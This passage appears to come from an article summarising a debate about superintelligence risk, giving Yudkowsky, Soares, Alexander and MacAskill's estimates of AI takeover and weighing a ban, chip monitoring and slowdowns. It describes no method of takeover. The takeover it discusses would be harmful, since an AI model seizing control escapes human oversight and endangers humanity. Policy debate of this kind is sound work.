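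Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on the race to superintelligence, and suggest that monitoring might begin at more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024. Alexander puts MIRI's estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at around 95 to 99 percent, and his own at under 25 percent. MacAskill, who puts the risk of an AI takeover at 1 to 10 percent, prefers to pursue many measures at once, including technical research, regulation and ways to slow down the most dangerous period. He worries that a badly designed halt would let lagging companies catch up, so that more would be racing when work resumed. Bensinger answers that nobody would put their family on a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing. MacAskill has since said that the option to slow AI development would be extremely valuable, and Harms would accept his broad approach as long as it includes shutting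 down advanced training runs.
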